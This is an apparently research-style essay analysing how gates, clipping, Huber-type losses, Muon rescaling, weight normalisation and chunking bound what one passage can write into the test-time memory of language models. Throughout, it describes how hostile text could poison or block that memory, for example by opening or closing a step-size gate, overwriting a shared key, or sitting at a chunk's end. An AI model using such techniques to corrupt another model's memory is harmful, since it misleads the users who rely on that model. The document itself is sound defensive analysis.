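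An attacker can choose words but can't directly choose the vectors the gate receives, so perhaps no readable passage can push a trained gate near its ceiling. The perplexity and accuracy figures above are averages over ordinary text and images, so they can't be used to check this. Until someone measures how far real text can push a particular model's gate, it seems reasonable to count the learned gate as an improvement in average performance and only its ceiling as protection.

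A ceiling on the step size also doesn't stop an input from making the step too small. A sigmoid can come arbitrarily close to zero, so a passage that lowers the gate for the sentences after it could keep a true and important fact out of the memory. This attack would leave no large write to detect.

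## What does clipping the gradient or the error guarantee?

Even with a bounded step size, a large error can produce a large write. Clipping prevents this by shrinking any gradient or error that exceeds a fixed size, but it must happen in the inner loop to limit what a document can write when the model is in use. Almost every language model clips gradients somewhere, usually in the outer loop, where clipping limits how far one training batch can move the slow weights. Feng and colleagues, for example, list gradient clipping at 1.0 among the training settings for the models they pretrain from scratch.

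Clipping outer-loop gradients is easy to confuse with clipping inner-loop errors because published settings can use the same threshold for both. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies them as two separate limits, each set to 1.

### Clipping the gradient by its length

Norm clipping replaces the inner-loop gradient g with

g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

A gradient of length c or less stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length c. The write then has size at most βc, however long the key or value is and however many layers the memory has. With c = 1 and the same β of 0.5, the write of size 500 in the earlier example shrinks to 0.5. (For a learned step size, β here means its ceiling, and a forgetting gate can still clear the memory.)

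For a linear memory, the cap also limits the change in what the memory returns for a query q to βc‖q‖. A memory with several layers has no such limit. Take the two-weight memory from earlier, which returns w₂w₁k, with both weights at 3, a key of 1, a value of 10 and β = 0.5. The error before the write is 1. Clipping at c = 1 limits the size of the write to 0.5, but the output still changes by 2.25, so the error becomes −1.25. This is larger in size than the original error, though much smaller than the −10.25 that results without clipping.

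Clipping doesn't fix an unstable step size in a linear memory either. With a key of length 2 and β = 0.9, the earlier example in which repeated writes made the error grow, a write clipped at c = 1 changes the error by at most βc‖k‖ = 1.8. An error of 1 goes to −0.8, then back to 1, and keeps alternating, so it stays small but never converges.

Clipping also weakens corrections, so it can slow the repair of a bad memory as well as its build-up. Suppose two copies of a memory return 0 and 5 for the same unit key because one was updated on misleading text. Both then receive the value 20 for that key. Without clipping, β = 0.5 halves the difference between them to 2.5. With c = 1, both errors exceed the limit, so both copies move by 0.5 and the difference stays at 5. A later section calculates how much clipping limits the storage of true information.

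### A cap on each chunk in a 4-billion-parameter model

Feng and colleagues use norm clipping in the inner loop when they evaluate their adapted version of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. They compute one update matrix for each chunk, and if its length exceeds 0.00001, they scale it down to that length before applying it. Their pseudocode omits this step, but they describe it in the appendix and say they use it for numerical stability on long texts.

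The cap ensures that the accumulated updates grow no faster than the number of chunks. This is weaker than the appendix's claim that the cap prevents them from growing without bound. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, one of the two sizes that worked best in the ablation, a text of 256,000 tokens has 250 chunks. Together they can move the memory by up to 0.0025β, and a text twice as long can move it up to twice as far.

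The memory remained useful under this cap. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, the model scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens and 43.9% at 256,000. The same base model with the same further training but no fast weights scored 74.8% and 41.7%. Feng and colleagues give no scores without the cap and don't report how many chunks exceed it, so we can't tell how the cap affects performance. If nearly every chunk exceeds it, the cap in effect rescales all updates to the same size, which is a different kind of limit and has its own problems.

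### Clipping single entries, or the weights themselves

Element-wise clipping limits each entry of the gradient to between −c and c. A memory of 128 × 128 weights has 16,384 entries, so the norm of the write can still reach 128βc. Clipping each entry can also change the write's direction. Suppose a memory with a single row has an error of 10 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The delta rule would write a multiple of (6, 8), which doesn't affect the unrelated query (0.8, −0.6). Clipping each entry at 1 turns (6, 8) into (1, 1), and with β = 0.5 the answer for the unrelated query moves by 0.1. Norm clipping would have kept the original direction and left that answer unchanged.

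A designer can also limit the memory itself. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping W inside a ball of fixed radius to avoid infinite values and unstable training. Clipping every weight to between −w and w is a similar limit. Either one bounds the whole memory no matter how many inputs arrive, which clipping single writes can't do. But neither does much to limit one input, because a single write could still move every weight from one end of its range to the other.

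Limits on the weights also apply to designs that have no inner-loop gradient to clip. *Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Nzoyem, Keshtmand and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, WARP. At each step, WARP multiplies its fast weights by a learned matrix, then adds a second learned matrix times the difference between the current input and the previous one. The first matrix starts training as the identity. If it remains the identity, a brief spike in the input does no lasting harm, because the jump up and the jump back cancel. Clipping the weights can break that cancellation. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the limits are −1 and 1, and a spike adds 5. The weight stops at 1. When the input returns to normal, the model subtracts 5 and the weight stops at −1, so clipping has turned a brief spike into a lasting change from 0.5 to −1.

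### Error clipping and the Huber loss

Error clipping limits e = v − Wk before the model multiplies it by the key. It amounts to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which comes from robust statistics. For one component eᵢ of the error, this loss is

½eᵢ² if |eᵢ| ≤ c, and c|eᵢ| − ½c² if |eᵢ| > c

The second formula makes large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square, and the ½c² makes the two pieces meet at c. The derivative with respect to eᵢ is eᵢ in the first case and c or −c in the second, which is just eᵢ clipped to the range from −c to c. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ lowers eᵢ in proportion to kⱼ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is −clip(eᵢ)kⱼ. One gradient step then gives

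W + β clip(e)kᵀ

which is the delta rule with a clipped error. Applying the same loss to the length of the whole error clips e by its norm instead.

In both versions of error clipping, the write still scales with the key's length, so clipping bounds the write only if something also bounds the key. With c = 1, β = 0.5 and a key of length 10, a write can be as large as 5 under the norm version. The delta rule's stability condition also applies to errors too small to be clipped. For the same key, the effective step is 50, so an error of 0.01 becomes −0.49 and then 24. The clip takes effect only once the error exceeds 1 in size, and the error then swings between about −26 and 24.

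The table gives the largest possible write into a linear memory that stores m-component values under n-component keys. The last column assumes m = n = 128, unit keys and β = c = 1.

| What the limit applies to | Largest write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by norm | βc | 1 |
| Gradient, by entry | βc√(mn) | 128 |
| Error, by norm | βc‖k‖ | 1 |
| Error, by component | βc√m‖k‖ | 11.3 |
| Weights, by entry | 2c√(mn) | 256 |

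### A second memory for errors

Lai and colleagues clip errors in models that have two linear memories. The base memory W stores keys and values as usual, and a second memory, R, stores W's errors. For each token, the model computes the error v − Wk, clips each component to [−1, 1], and writes the result into R at the same key. It then adds the outputs of the two memories. Residual Linear Attention uses the additive rule for both memories, and Residual Delta Net uses the delta rule for both.

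The clip is meant to keep R stable when W briefly makes large errors. Lai and colleagues clip only the input to R, rather than using the Huber loss for W itself, because that loss would make W's update non-linear and hard to compute for many tokens in parallel. As a smooth alternative, they mention passing the error through tanh, which also keeps each component between −1 and 1.

The write to W is therefore unclipped, even for an anomalous value. Suppose the value 1,000 arrives at a unit key, followed by the ordinary value 1 at the same key. The step size is 0.5 for W and 1 for R, and there is no decay. When the second token arrives, W returns 500 for that key, but the model's output should be 1.

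| Model | Output with errors clipped at 1 | Output without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Residual Linear Attention | 500 | 1,001 |
| Residual Delta Net | 499 | 1 |

In the additive model, the clip halves the damage, because without it R would have stored the anomalous value too. In the delta-rule model, the clip prevents R from replacing its old content with exactly the correction that W needs.

In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the additive model also depended more on clipping than Residual Delta Net did. Removing either the clip or the normalisation of keys and queries made the additive model's activations explode during training and raised its loss. Removing the clip from Residual Delta Net hardly changed training, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the stability of the delta rule. These experiments measured stability over ordinary training text, not the effect of a single disruptive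 passage on either model.

### A learned threshold in Yaad

*It's All Connected* presents MIRAS, a framework that describes sequence models by their memory structure, inner loss, retention and learning algorithm. Yaad, one of its example models, uses a Huber-type loss. Behrouz and colleagues argue that squared error is too sensitive to outliers, and they want a memory that limits the effect of extreme tokens.

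Yaad takes an ordinary squared-error step when the length of the error is at most a threshold δ. Above δ, it uses the gradient of the summed absolute errors, multiplied by δ. In a linear memory with key k and m-component values, that gradient has size √m‖k‖ however large the error is, so the write is bounded if δ and ‖k‖ are. The rule differs from the Huber loss because the size of the write jumps at δ. If we take the formula literally, with the ½ in the squared loss and 128-component values, the write is about 11 times as large for an error just above δ as for one just below it.

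Yaad limits the error and normalises the keys, but this doesn't give a fixed bound on the write, because its memory is a two-layer network and the gradient also depends on the network's current weights. The threshold δ is another weak point, because the model computes it from the token. A passage might raise its own threshold, just as it might open a step-size gate, and the paper states no maximum for δ.

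The ablation suggests that letting the threshold depend on the input improves performance. The full model had an average language-modelling score of 53.98. The score fell to 53.04 without the part of the loss that limits large errors, and to 52.19 with a threshold that didn't depend on the input. The fixed threshold is easier to reason about, but it did worse than having no limit. The differences are small, though, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

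There is also little direct evidence that the loss makes Yaad robust to outliers. In one test, models had to retrieve an item hidden in synthetic noise. At 8,000 tokens, Yaad scored 94.4%, while DeltaNet, which uses plain squared error, scored 98.6%. Moneta, another MIRAS model, scored 98.8%, even though its loss uses the cube of the error, so its gradient grows with the error's square. Yaad did far better than DeltaNet on the other two retrieval tasks. The models also differ in memory structure and retention, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the loss. The hidden item may also be the surprising input, in which case writing it strongly would improve the score.

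### Clip each token, or clip the sum?

When a model combines a chunk of tokens into one write, it can clip the tokens' gradients before adding them or clip the sum. Suppose a chunk has 16 tokens whose gradients are mutually orthogonal. Fifteen have length 1 and one, the loud token, has length 100. Their sum has length √(15 + 10,000), or about 100.07. The table shows how much each token contributes, before multiplication by β.

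| Clipping | Loud token | Each other token | Whole chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100.07 |
| Sum clipped to 1 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Each token clipped to 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each token clipped to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Clipping the sum keeps the chunk's write small, but the loud token makes up nearly all of it. The other 15 tokens contribute only 0.01 each, down from about 0.26 without the loud token. The loud token therefore does harm both by adding its own content and by displacing theirs. The difference between the chunk's write with and without it has length 1.39, more than the limit of 1. If its gradient pointed against the others, that length could come close to 2.

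Clipping each token's gradient before summing gives a stronger guarantee. If the model computes all the chunk's gradients from the same starting memory, removing the loud token changes the write by exactly that token's clipped contribution, which is at most βc. The chunk's total can still be larger. It is 4 in this example and could reach 16 if all the gradients pointed in the same direction. Guaranteeing that the total never exceeds 1 would require clipping each token at 1/16.

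Per-token clipping need not take much computation. For a linear memory, a token's gradient has length ‖e‖‖k‖, so the model can compute the scaling factor from e and k without building a separate matrix for each token.

Lai and colleagues clip each token's error before it enters the memory, and Yaad compares each token's error with the threshold before combining gradients. Feng and colleagues instead cap the finished update for a whole chunk. This limits how much the chunk can affect later text, but it doesn't protect ordinary tokens from another token in the chunk whose contribution to the update is unusually large.

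### Does the threshold matter much in practice?

*MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares several clipping thresholds for the inner loop of a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. During training, the inner loop takes two gradient steps on a small set of added weights, which start from zero for each batch. The outer loop then updates the base model with those fast weights in place. By default, the inner loop uses a step size of 0.1 and clips gradients at 1.0.

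They tested the variants on BABILong-1K, which scatters the facts needed to answer a question through a text of about 1,000 tokens. "Local" normalisation treats each parameter's gradient separately, and "global" normalisation treats all the gradients together.

| Normalisation | Clipping threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| Local | 1.0 | 0.684 |
| Local | 2.0 | 0.640 |
| Local | none | 0.682 |
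| Global | not given separately | 0.632 |

All five beat the same base model trained without an inner loop, which scored 0.538. Pei and colleagues conclude that local normalisation matters more than the exact threshold.

The results are weak evidence for any particular threshold. The score at 2.0 is more than 0.04 below the scores at 1.0 and with no clipping, which are almost identical. Raising the threshold makes clipping rarer, so 2.0 falls between those two settings and we would expect it to score about the same. Some unusual interaction could explain the gap, but chance is a simpler explanation. All the BABILong-1K scores in the paper are multiples of 0.002, which would fit a test of 500 questions. The sampling error of a single score on such a test is about 0.02, not counting variation between training runs. The ablation covers one base model and one benchmark, and the paper reports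 no repeated runs.

The test also has no deliberately disruptive input, so it can't show whether a lower threshold would have protected the memory. The 0.052 gap between local and global normalisation is about the same size as the unexplained dips at 0.5 and 2.0, so even the preference for local normalisation needs confirming with more runs.

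## What happens when every update is rescaled to the same size?

Clipping shrinks an update only when it is longer than the limit. Update normalisation rescales short updates as well. Its simplest form replaces the inner-loop gradient g with

c · g/‖g‖

so the write has size βc for every gradient except zero. With c = 1, clipping turns gradients of length 0.01, 1 and 100 into lengths 0.01, 1 and 1, while normalisation gives all three length 1. Both methods put the same ceiling on a write, but they treat an input that the memory already handles well very differently.

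Suppose a linear memory has an error of 0.1 for a unit key, and the text keeps repeating the same key and value. With a step size of β = 0.5, clipping does not change the small gradient, so the error falls to 0.05 and then to 0.025. Normalisation makes every write 0.5 long, so the error alternates between 0.1 and −0.4. A predictable passage then changes the memory as much as a surprising one, and if its small gradient is mostly noise, the rescaling amplifies that noise.

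*Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate form of normalisation in LaCT, a layer that writes to its memory once per large chunk. LaCT's inner loss is an inner product, so the length of its gradient is not a clean measure of surprise. Normalisation in LaCT mainly removes the effect of long value vectors and high learned step sizes.

### How Muon rescales an update

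LaCT's normalisation comes from Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 for ordinary training. Muon splits the update matrix into separate directions and rescales each one, rather than rescaling the matrix as a whole.

We can write any matrix G as a sum

G = s₁p₁r₁ᵀ + s₂p₂r₂ᵀ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are p₁, p₂ and so on. The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction. If G is an update to a linear memory, it adds s₁p₁ to the answer for the query r₁, s₂p₂ to the answer for r₂, and so on. Exact Muon keeps all the directions and sets every strength above zero to 1.

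Finding the directions explicitly is slow on graphics processors, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides G by its total length, so that no strength exceeds 1. It then replaces the result X with

3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

and repeats this step until it has done it five times. The matrix (XXᵀ)X has the same directions as X, but with each strength cubed, and (XXᵀ)²X has each strength raised to the fifth power. Every strength s therefore changes on its own, to

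3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A very weak direction becomes about 3.4 times stronger at each step. Once a direction is strong, the middle term limits its growth, and its strength ends up between about 0.7 and 1.2. No direction's strength ever exceeds about 1.2, whatever the chunk contains.

For a linear memory, one chunk can therefore shift the answer for a query q by at most about 1.2‖q‖, before any further step size is applied. LaCT's memory is a small network with three weight matrices, and Muon rescales each matrix's update separately, so the limit applies to the change in each matrix, not in the network's output.

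### The loud token again

The 16-token chunk from the discussion of clipping shows what Muon adds. Fifteen tokens have gradients of length 1, and the loud token has a gradient of length 100. We also assume here that the 16 keys are at right angles to each other, and that the 16 errors (or values, for an inner-product loss) are too, so each token has its own direction.

Dividing the summed gradient by its total length gives the loud token a strength of 0.999 and every other token 0.01, as clipping the sum to 1 did. Exact Muon gives all 16 tokens a strength of 1, so removing the loud token would remove its direction from the update and leave the other 15 unchanged.

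The five-step approximation comes close to this unless the loud token is extremely loud. The table shows the strengths that the published coefficients produce.

| Loud token's gradient | Each other token, after dividing by total length | Each other token, after five steps | Loud token, after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.048 | 0.70 |

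Five steps can strengthen a weak direction by a factor of at most 3.4445⁵, or about 485. A loud token can therefore still crowd out the others, but only if its gradient is thousands of times as long as theirs. Cai and colleagues use a different set of coefficients for each of the five steps. This brings the strengths in the first row much closer to 1, at 1.02 for the ordinary tokens and 0.98 for the loud one, but it strengthens very weak directions by almost the same factor as before, about 493.

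*ATLAS* (2025) uses Muon in its inner loop because plain gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, and it makes the number of Newton–Schulz steps adjustable, so that more computation can be used to improve memorisation. With LaCT's coefficients, two more steps would raise the ordinary tokens in the last row from 0.048 to 0.55, so the number of steps also controls how much of a loud token's advantage remains. *ATLAS* also applies weight decay, which fades the old memory. If every write has strength at most 1 and the retention factor is 0.99, the total strength of the writes can never exceed 100.

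### What Muon leaves unprotected

Muon limits the strength of each direction in a write but not the number of directions. Under exact Muon, a chunk that repeats one key and value produces a write of length 1, and the 16 tokens above produce one of length 4. A write to a 128 × 128 memory can have up to 128 directions, so a varied enough chunk can produce a write of length √128, or about 11.3.

Muon also can't separate tokens that have the same key. If the loud token shares a key with an ordinary token, their gradients merge into a single direction, in which the loud token's content outweighs the other's by 100 to 1. Muon sets the strength of that mixture to 1 but keeps the proportions. A planted statement with the same key as a true one can therefore still overwhelm it within a chunk.

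Another problem is that rescaling limits large inputs but can make small ones more influential, because it strengthens weak directions. Suppose the strongest direction in a chunk has strength 1, another has strength 0.01, and one more token adds −0.02 to the weaker one. Without Muon, that token changes the update by 0.02. With Muon, the weaker direction goes from about 0.70 to −0.70, so the same token changes the update by 1.4, which is 70 times as much.

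### What is left for the learned step size to do

LaCT computes a step size for each token with a softplus function. Unlike a sigmoid, softplus has no upper limit, so a token's step size could become very large. Zhang, Bi and colleagues point out that with Muon the step sizes express only the relative importance of tokens within a chunk. If every step size in the chunk becomes 10 times larger, so does the summed gradient, and Muon cancels the change when it divides that gradient by its norm. They also found that their image models with Muon weren't sensitive to the scale of the step sizes.

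Rescaling helps against a passage designed to open the gate, but it also prevents the gate from weakening the update from a whole chunk. Suppose a chunk contains only advertisements, and the gate gives every token a rate 100 times lower than usual. Without momentum, Muon writes the chunk as strongly as it would have at the usual rates.

Relative rates also matter less than the remark suggests if each token has its own direction. Tokens with rates of 0.001 and 0.1 are then written at about the same strength. In practice, though, tokens have to share directions. LaCT's 760-million-parameter language model combines 2,048 tokens into each write, but each of its memory matrices has only 384 directions. Where tokens overlap, the rates still determine which tokens contribute most to the mixture.

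With momentum, LaCT's Muon version adds each new gradient to a faded sum of earlier ones and then applies Muon to the total. Some of Cai and colleagues' models divide the memory into separate parts, called experts, and send each token to one of them. They note that an expert that receives no tokens from a chunk can still change through its momentum. The fading doesn't shrink this change, because Muon scales the sum back up and writes the same directions at the same strength each time. If momentum halves the old sum at every chunk, only 0.1% of it is left after 10 chunks, but the tenth write is as large as the first. Under ordinary momentum, one gradient's contributions add up to a finite total, but here they have no such limit until the expert receives new tokens. An expert that receives none is probably rare, since every chunk has thousands of tokens.

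### Keeping the memory itself at a fixed length

After subtracting each update from W, LaCT also normalises the memory by rescaling the weights to a fixed length. In Cai and colleagues' models, this rescaling applies to each row of a matrix.

Suppose the row has length 1 and the write adds something of length w at right angles to it. The new length is √(1 + w²), so restoring it to 1 multiplies the old content by

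1/√(1 + w²)

Under weight normalisation, a write of length 0.1 leaves 99.5% of the old content, a write of length 1 leaves 71%, and a write of length 100 leaves 1%. The normalisation therefore acts as a retention factor that depends on the size of the write. It keeps the memory from growing without bound, but new content always displaces old content. Without another limit, a single chunk that produces a very large write can displace nearly all of it.

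Muon limits the size of each update. For a full-rank square matrix, exact Muon produces an update whose rows all have length 1. The rows of LaCT's default starting weights are also about that long, so a varied chunk can produce an update about as large as the weights it changes.

How long a write then survives depends on which copy of the memory the model rescales. LaCT's pseudocode rescales the memory in place, and the next write builds on the result. Cai and colleagues do the same in their language models with experts, but their image models and their language models without experts keep a second copy, called the master accumulator. Each write goes into this copy at full size, and the model rescales only the copy that it reads from and uses to compute gradients. (They describe LaCT as working this way too, which doesn't match its pseudocode.)

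The table compares the two methods for a row that starts at length 1 and receives seven writes at right angles to each other. Each figure is the strength of a write in the row the model reads after the seventh write.

| Writes | In place: first write | In place: last write | Accumulator: first write | Accumulator: last write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of length 1 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| First of length 100, others of length 1 | 0.125 | 0.71 | 0.9997 | 0.01 |

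Rescaling in place favours recent text, so even a very large write fades quickly. The accumulator gives equal writes equal shares, so a late write has a smaller share when it arrives than an early one did. After 99 writes of length 1, each has a share of only 0.1. The accumulator also preserves a large write's advantage. About 10,000 writes of length 1 would have to follow the write of length 100 before their combined length matched it.

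Cai and colleagues' image models use the accumulator without Muon or momentum. Nothing in their update rule shrinks a large write before it enters the accumulator, although the weights the model reads from always have a fixed length.

### Does Muon improve the models?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues introduced these methods to keep accumulated updates from exploding or fading and to improve results. They compared three versions of LaCT's update: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Muon with momentum. The table gives RULER retrieval scores, in percent and averaged over three tasks, for texts of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. In the single-item tasks, the model must find one item hidden in a long text. The harder tasks involve several keys, questions or values.

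| Model and update | Single item, 4,000 | Single item, 16,000 | Harder tasks, 4,000 | Harder tasks, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, plain | 70.5 | 18.2 | 38.8 | 14.5 |
| 760M, momentum | 89.9 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 18.5 |
| 760M, Muon with momentum | 77.9 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| 3B, momentum | 97.1 | 55.3 | 90.4 | 27.5 |
| 3B, Muon with momentum | 98.1 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 32.0 |

Momentum alone accounts for most of Muon's large gain over plain gradient descent in the smaller model. The fairer comparison is between Muon and gradient descent when both use momentum, and there the results are mixed. Zhang, Bi and colleagues describe Muon as consistently better, which is true of the two retrieval tasks they plot but not of the full set of scores. In the larger model, Muon gains 24 points on single items at 16,000 tokens but loses 42 points on the harder tasks at 4,000.

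The smallest differences in the table could easily be chance. When Cai and colleagues trained one 124-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds, its average RULER score ranged from 14.5 to 16.6. The two large gaps are much harder to explain by chance, so Muon probably changes what the larger model retrieves well.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues also report that Muon gave the best results of the three updates in language modelling and in view synthesis, where a model renders a scene from new angles. They left it out of video generation because it made no significant difference to the validation loss there. Muon also slows training somewhat. The 3-billion-parameter model processed 4,300 tokens per second with Muon and 4,900 with momentum alone.

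All three versions normalise the memory's weights, so comparing them can't show how much weight normalisation contributes. NVIDIA's project page for the study that flipped the sign of the inner-loop gradient lists weight normalisation among the design choices that are "not essential". Removing it also let the researchers compute the updates in parallel, because the memory no longer had to be rescaled after each write before the next could be computed. The drawback for limiting influence is that, without some other form of forgetting, writes of bounded size can still add up to a memory of any size.

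## How does updating in chunks change one token's share?

"Chunking" means two different things in these models. In DeltaNet and similar layers, it is a faster way to compute the token-by-token result, so it doesn't limit what any token can write. One delta-rule write turns W into W(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ, which multiplies the old memory by one matrix and adds another. Any number of consecutive writes also reduces to one multiplication and one addition, so a program can compute the effect of a whole block without storing the memory after every token. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* notes that in Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, another layer with a linear memory, the chunk length affects hardware use but not the output.

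In test-time training models, chunking changes the result. Sun and colleagues' layers, LaCT and TTT-E2E (the model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training*) compute every gradient in a chunk from the memory before the chunk, so the sixteenth token's write doesn't depend on the 15 before it in the chunk. Feng and colleagues' models are a partial exception. Their writes never depend on what the memory already holds, so chunking mainly changes when later tokens can read them.

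### Summing and averaging

Suppose a chunk consists of 16 copies of one key and value, with a key of length 1 and β = 0.5. Token-by-token writes halve the error 16 times and leave 0.5¹⁶ of it, or about 0.000015. If the model instead takes all 16 gradients at the old memory, they are identical. Their sum gives a write of 16 × 0.5 × ekᵀ, which is 8ekᵀ, and leaves an error of

(1 − 8)e = −7e

Summing the gradients corrects the same error eight times, and a second chunk of the same text would take the error to 49e. Averaging the gradients gives a write of 0.5ekᵀ, which leaves half the error.

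Summing the writes in a chunk does no harm when the keys are orthogonal, because no write then affects another token's error. It causes problems when a key repeats. The table shows the factor that multiplies the error for one key when a chunk of 16 contains several copies of it and the other keys are orthogonal to it.

| Copies in the chunk | Token by token | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
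| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.004 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.000015 | −7 | 0.5 |

If a chunk contains n copies of a token, summing their updates makes the error grow once nβ exceeds 2. At β = 0.05, that takes more than 40 copies, which a repeated advertisement might supply in a chunk of 2,048 tokens. In a linear memory with unit keys, averaging the updates instead keeps the write stable for any mixture of tokens, as long as β stays below 2.

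The drawback, shown in the first row, is that a token that appears once in an averaged chunk of 16 reduces its error by about 3%, compared with 50% if it were the only token in the update. If it appeared once in every chunk, halving the error would take 22 chunks. This applies equally to a single hostile token and a single important fact. But someone who fills the whole chunk with one claim gets the full 50% reduction.

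Averaging also doesn't cap the write. In a chunk of 16 tokens where the others contribute little, a value of length 1,000 still produces a write of about 31 into an empty memory. Averaging over 16 tokens with β = 8 is the same as summing with β = 0.5, so averaging protects the memory only if β is capped. The outer loop may also offset the smaller step, as it can any small step, by producing longer values.

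TTT-E2E averages the per-token losses in a chunk, while Feng and colleagues sum them, as do Zhang, Bi and colleagues in LaCT. Neither of these summed losses has a target value to overshoot, so repeating a token within a chunk makes the write larger unless a cap or Muon rescales it.

Taking every gradient at the old memory also means that a correction may not work if it arrives in the same chunk as the mistake. Suppose the memory correctly returns 2 for some unit key, β is 1, and a chunk contains a false value of 10 followed by the right value, 2. Updating token by token moves the memory to 10 and then back to 2. In a summed chunk, the correction matches the old memory, so its error is zero and it writes nothing, and the memory ends at 10. Averaging over 16 tokens would leave the memory at 2.5, a smaller error but still uncorrected. The same correction would work normally if it arrived one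 chunk later.

### A lone fact in an averaged chunk

TTT-E2E is a Transformer whose attention covers only roughly the last 8,000 tokens. Its fast weights are ordinary MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training. The inner loss is the whole model's next-token prediction loss, so surprise here means an improbable next token.

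The model averages the gradients of about 1,000 tokens before each write, so each token contributes about a thousandth of what the same gradient would write alone. Updating in chunks is faster, and it is also more stable because a step that depends on a single token can easily explode by chance.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training* tests whether models with 3 billion parameters can retrieve a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. The table compares TTT-E2E with a model that has the same attention window but no fast weights. The last row is the window's length divided by the text's length.

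| | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Window attention only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Share of text inside the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Both models apparently found the passkey when it was still inside the window and almost never otherwise, so the fast weights retained almost none of it. Averaging alone can't explain this, since Gated DeltaNet writes token by token and scored almost the same as window attention. But the result is consistent with averaging, which preserves whatever many tokens' gradients have in common and divides a component that only one token contributes by the chunk length. TTT-E2E still predicted ordinary text better than a Transformer with full attention, so its writes clearly stored something useful, though not this kind of detail.

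A hostile sentence that appears once would presumably fade in the same way, but a hostile style or theme that runs through a whole chunk would not.

### The delay before anything reads a write

In TTT-E2E, LaCT's language models, and Feng and colleagues' models, all the tokens in a chunk read the memory as it was before the chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that Sun and colleagues' layers have no such delay because each token reads a running total that already includes its own write.

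With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the first token's write cannot be read until 1,023 more tokens have been processed, while the last token's write is available to the next token. An author who can place text at the end of a chunk therefore avoids almost all of the delay.

The delay is useful because a finished write exists at the chunk boundary before it affects any output. An operator could measure its length there, as Feng and colleagues' cap does, or run the model on a few test questions with and without the write and discard it if the answers get worse. *End-to-End Test-Time Training* suggests, but doesn't test, training the memory on the model's own filtered or rephrased version of the chunk to guard against spurious input.

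Discarding a write at the chunk boundary protects only the longer-term memory and doesn't hide the text from the model. Within a chunk, the model has to carry information some other way, usually through attention over a window at least as long as the chunk. In TTT-E2E, the window is eight times as long as the chunk, so the model can still attend to a suspicious passage for thousands of tokens after an operator discards its write.

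These models need the attention. In a toy version of TTT-E2E with no attention and batches of 16, predictions got worse through each batch because the model could see only the current token and what it had stored before the batch began. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency* removed the attention from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 512-token chunks, and passkey retrieval fell from 95.6% to 0% on texts of 2K tokens. Removing the fast weights instead lowered it to 26.8%.

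### How long should a chunk be?

Published chunk lengths range from 16 tokens in Sun and colleagues' layers to a million in LaCT's image models, and hardware explains much of the range. Zhang, Bi and colleagues calculate that when a graphics processor multiplies a memory matrix by b tokens, it performs at most b operations for each byte it moves. An H100 needs about 290 operations per byte to run at full capacity, so updates every 16 to 64 tokens often use less than 5% of a processor's capacity. LaCT's language models use chunks of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

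Large chunks seem to make language modelling somewhat worse unless something compensates. With a linear memory of the same size, LaCT predicted text less well than gated linear attention, which writes token by token. LaCT did better only after Zhang, Bi and colleagues gave it a nonlinear memory six times as large and used the Muon optimizer to update it. But for rendering new views of a scene, where each image is a natural chunk, LaCT's linear version beat a token-by-token model with a memory of equal size.

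*End-to-End Test-Time Training* tested chunks of 1K to 8K tokens in a model with 760 million parameters, trained on texts of 8K tokens. Longer chunks raised the loss, from 2.805 at 1K to 2.825 at 8K. With 8K chunks, the only write comes at the end of the text, where no later token can use it, and the loss is almost the same as full attention's 2.827. These results don't isolate dilution, because longer chunks also reduce the number of useful writes, from seven with 1K chunks to one with 4K chunks. Chunks below 1K were hard to test because they were slow and unstable, and the instability suggests that averaging over many tokens helps keep this memory under control.

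Feng and colleagues found the best RULER scores with chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and preferred 1,024 for speed. This is a little surprising, because their writes barely depend on the chunk length and shorter chunks make the writes readable sooner. One possible reason is that their values include information about the next few tokens, but only those within the same chunk, so shorter chunks leave more values with some of that information missing. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency*, a model with 340 million parameters did slightly better with 512-token chunks than with 1,024-token chunks. WikiText perplexity was 25.5 against 25.6, and LAMBADA perplexity was 25.0 against 26.2.

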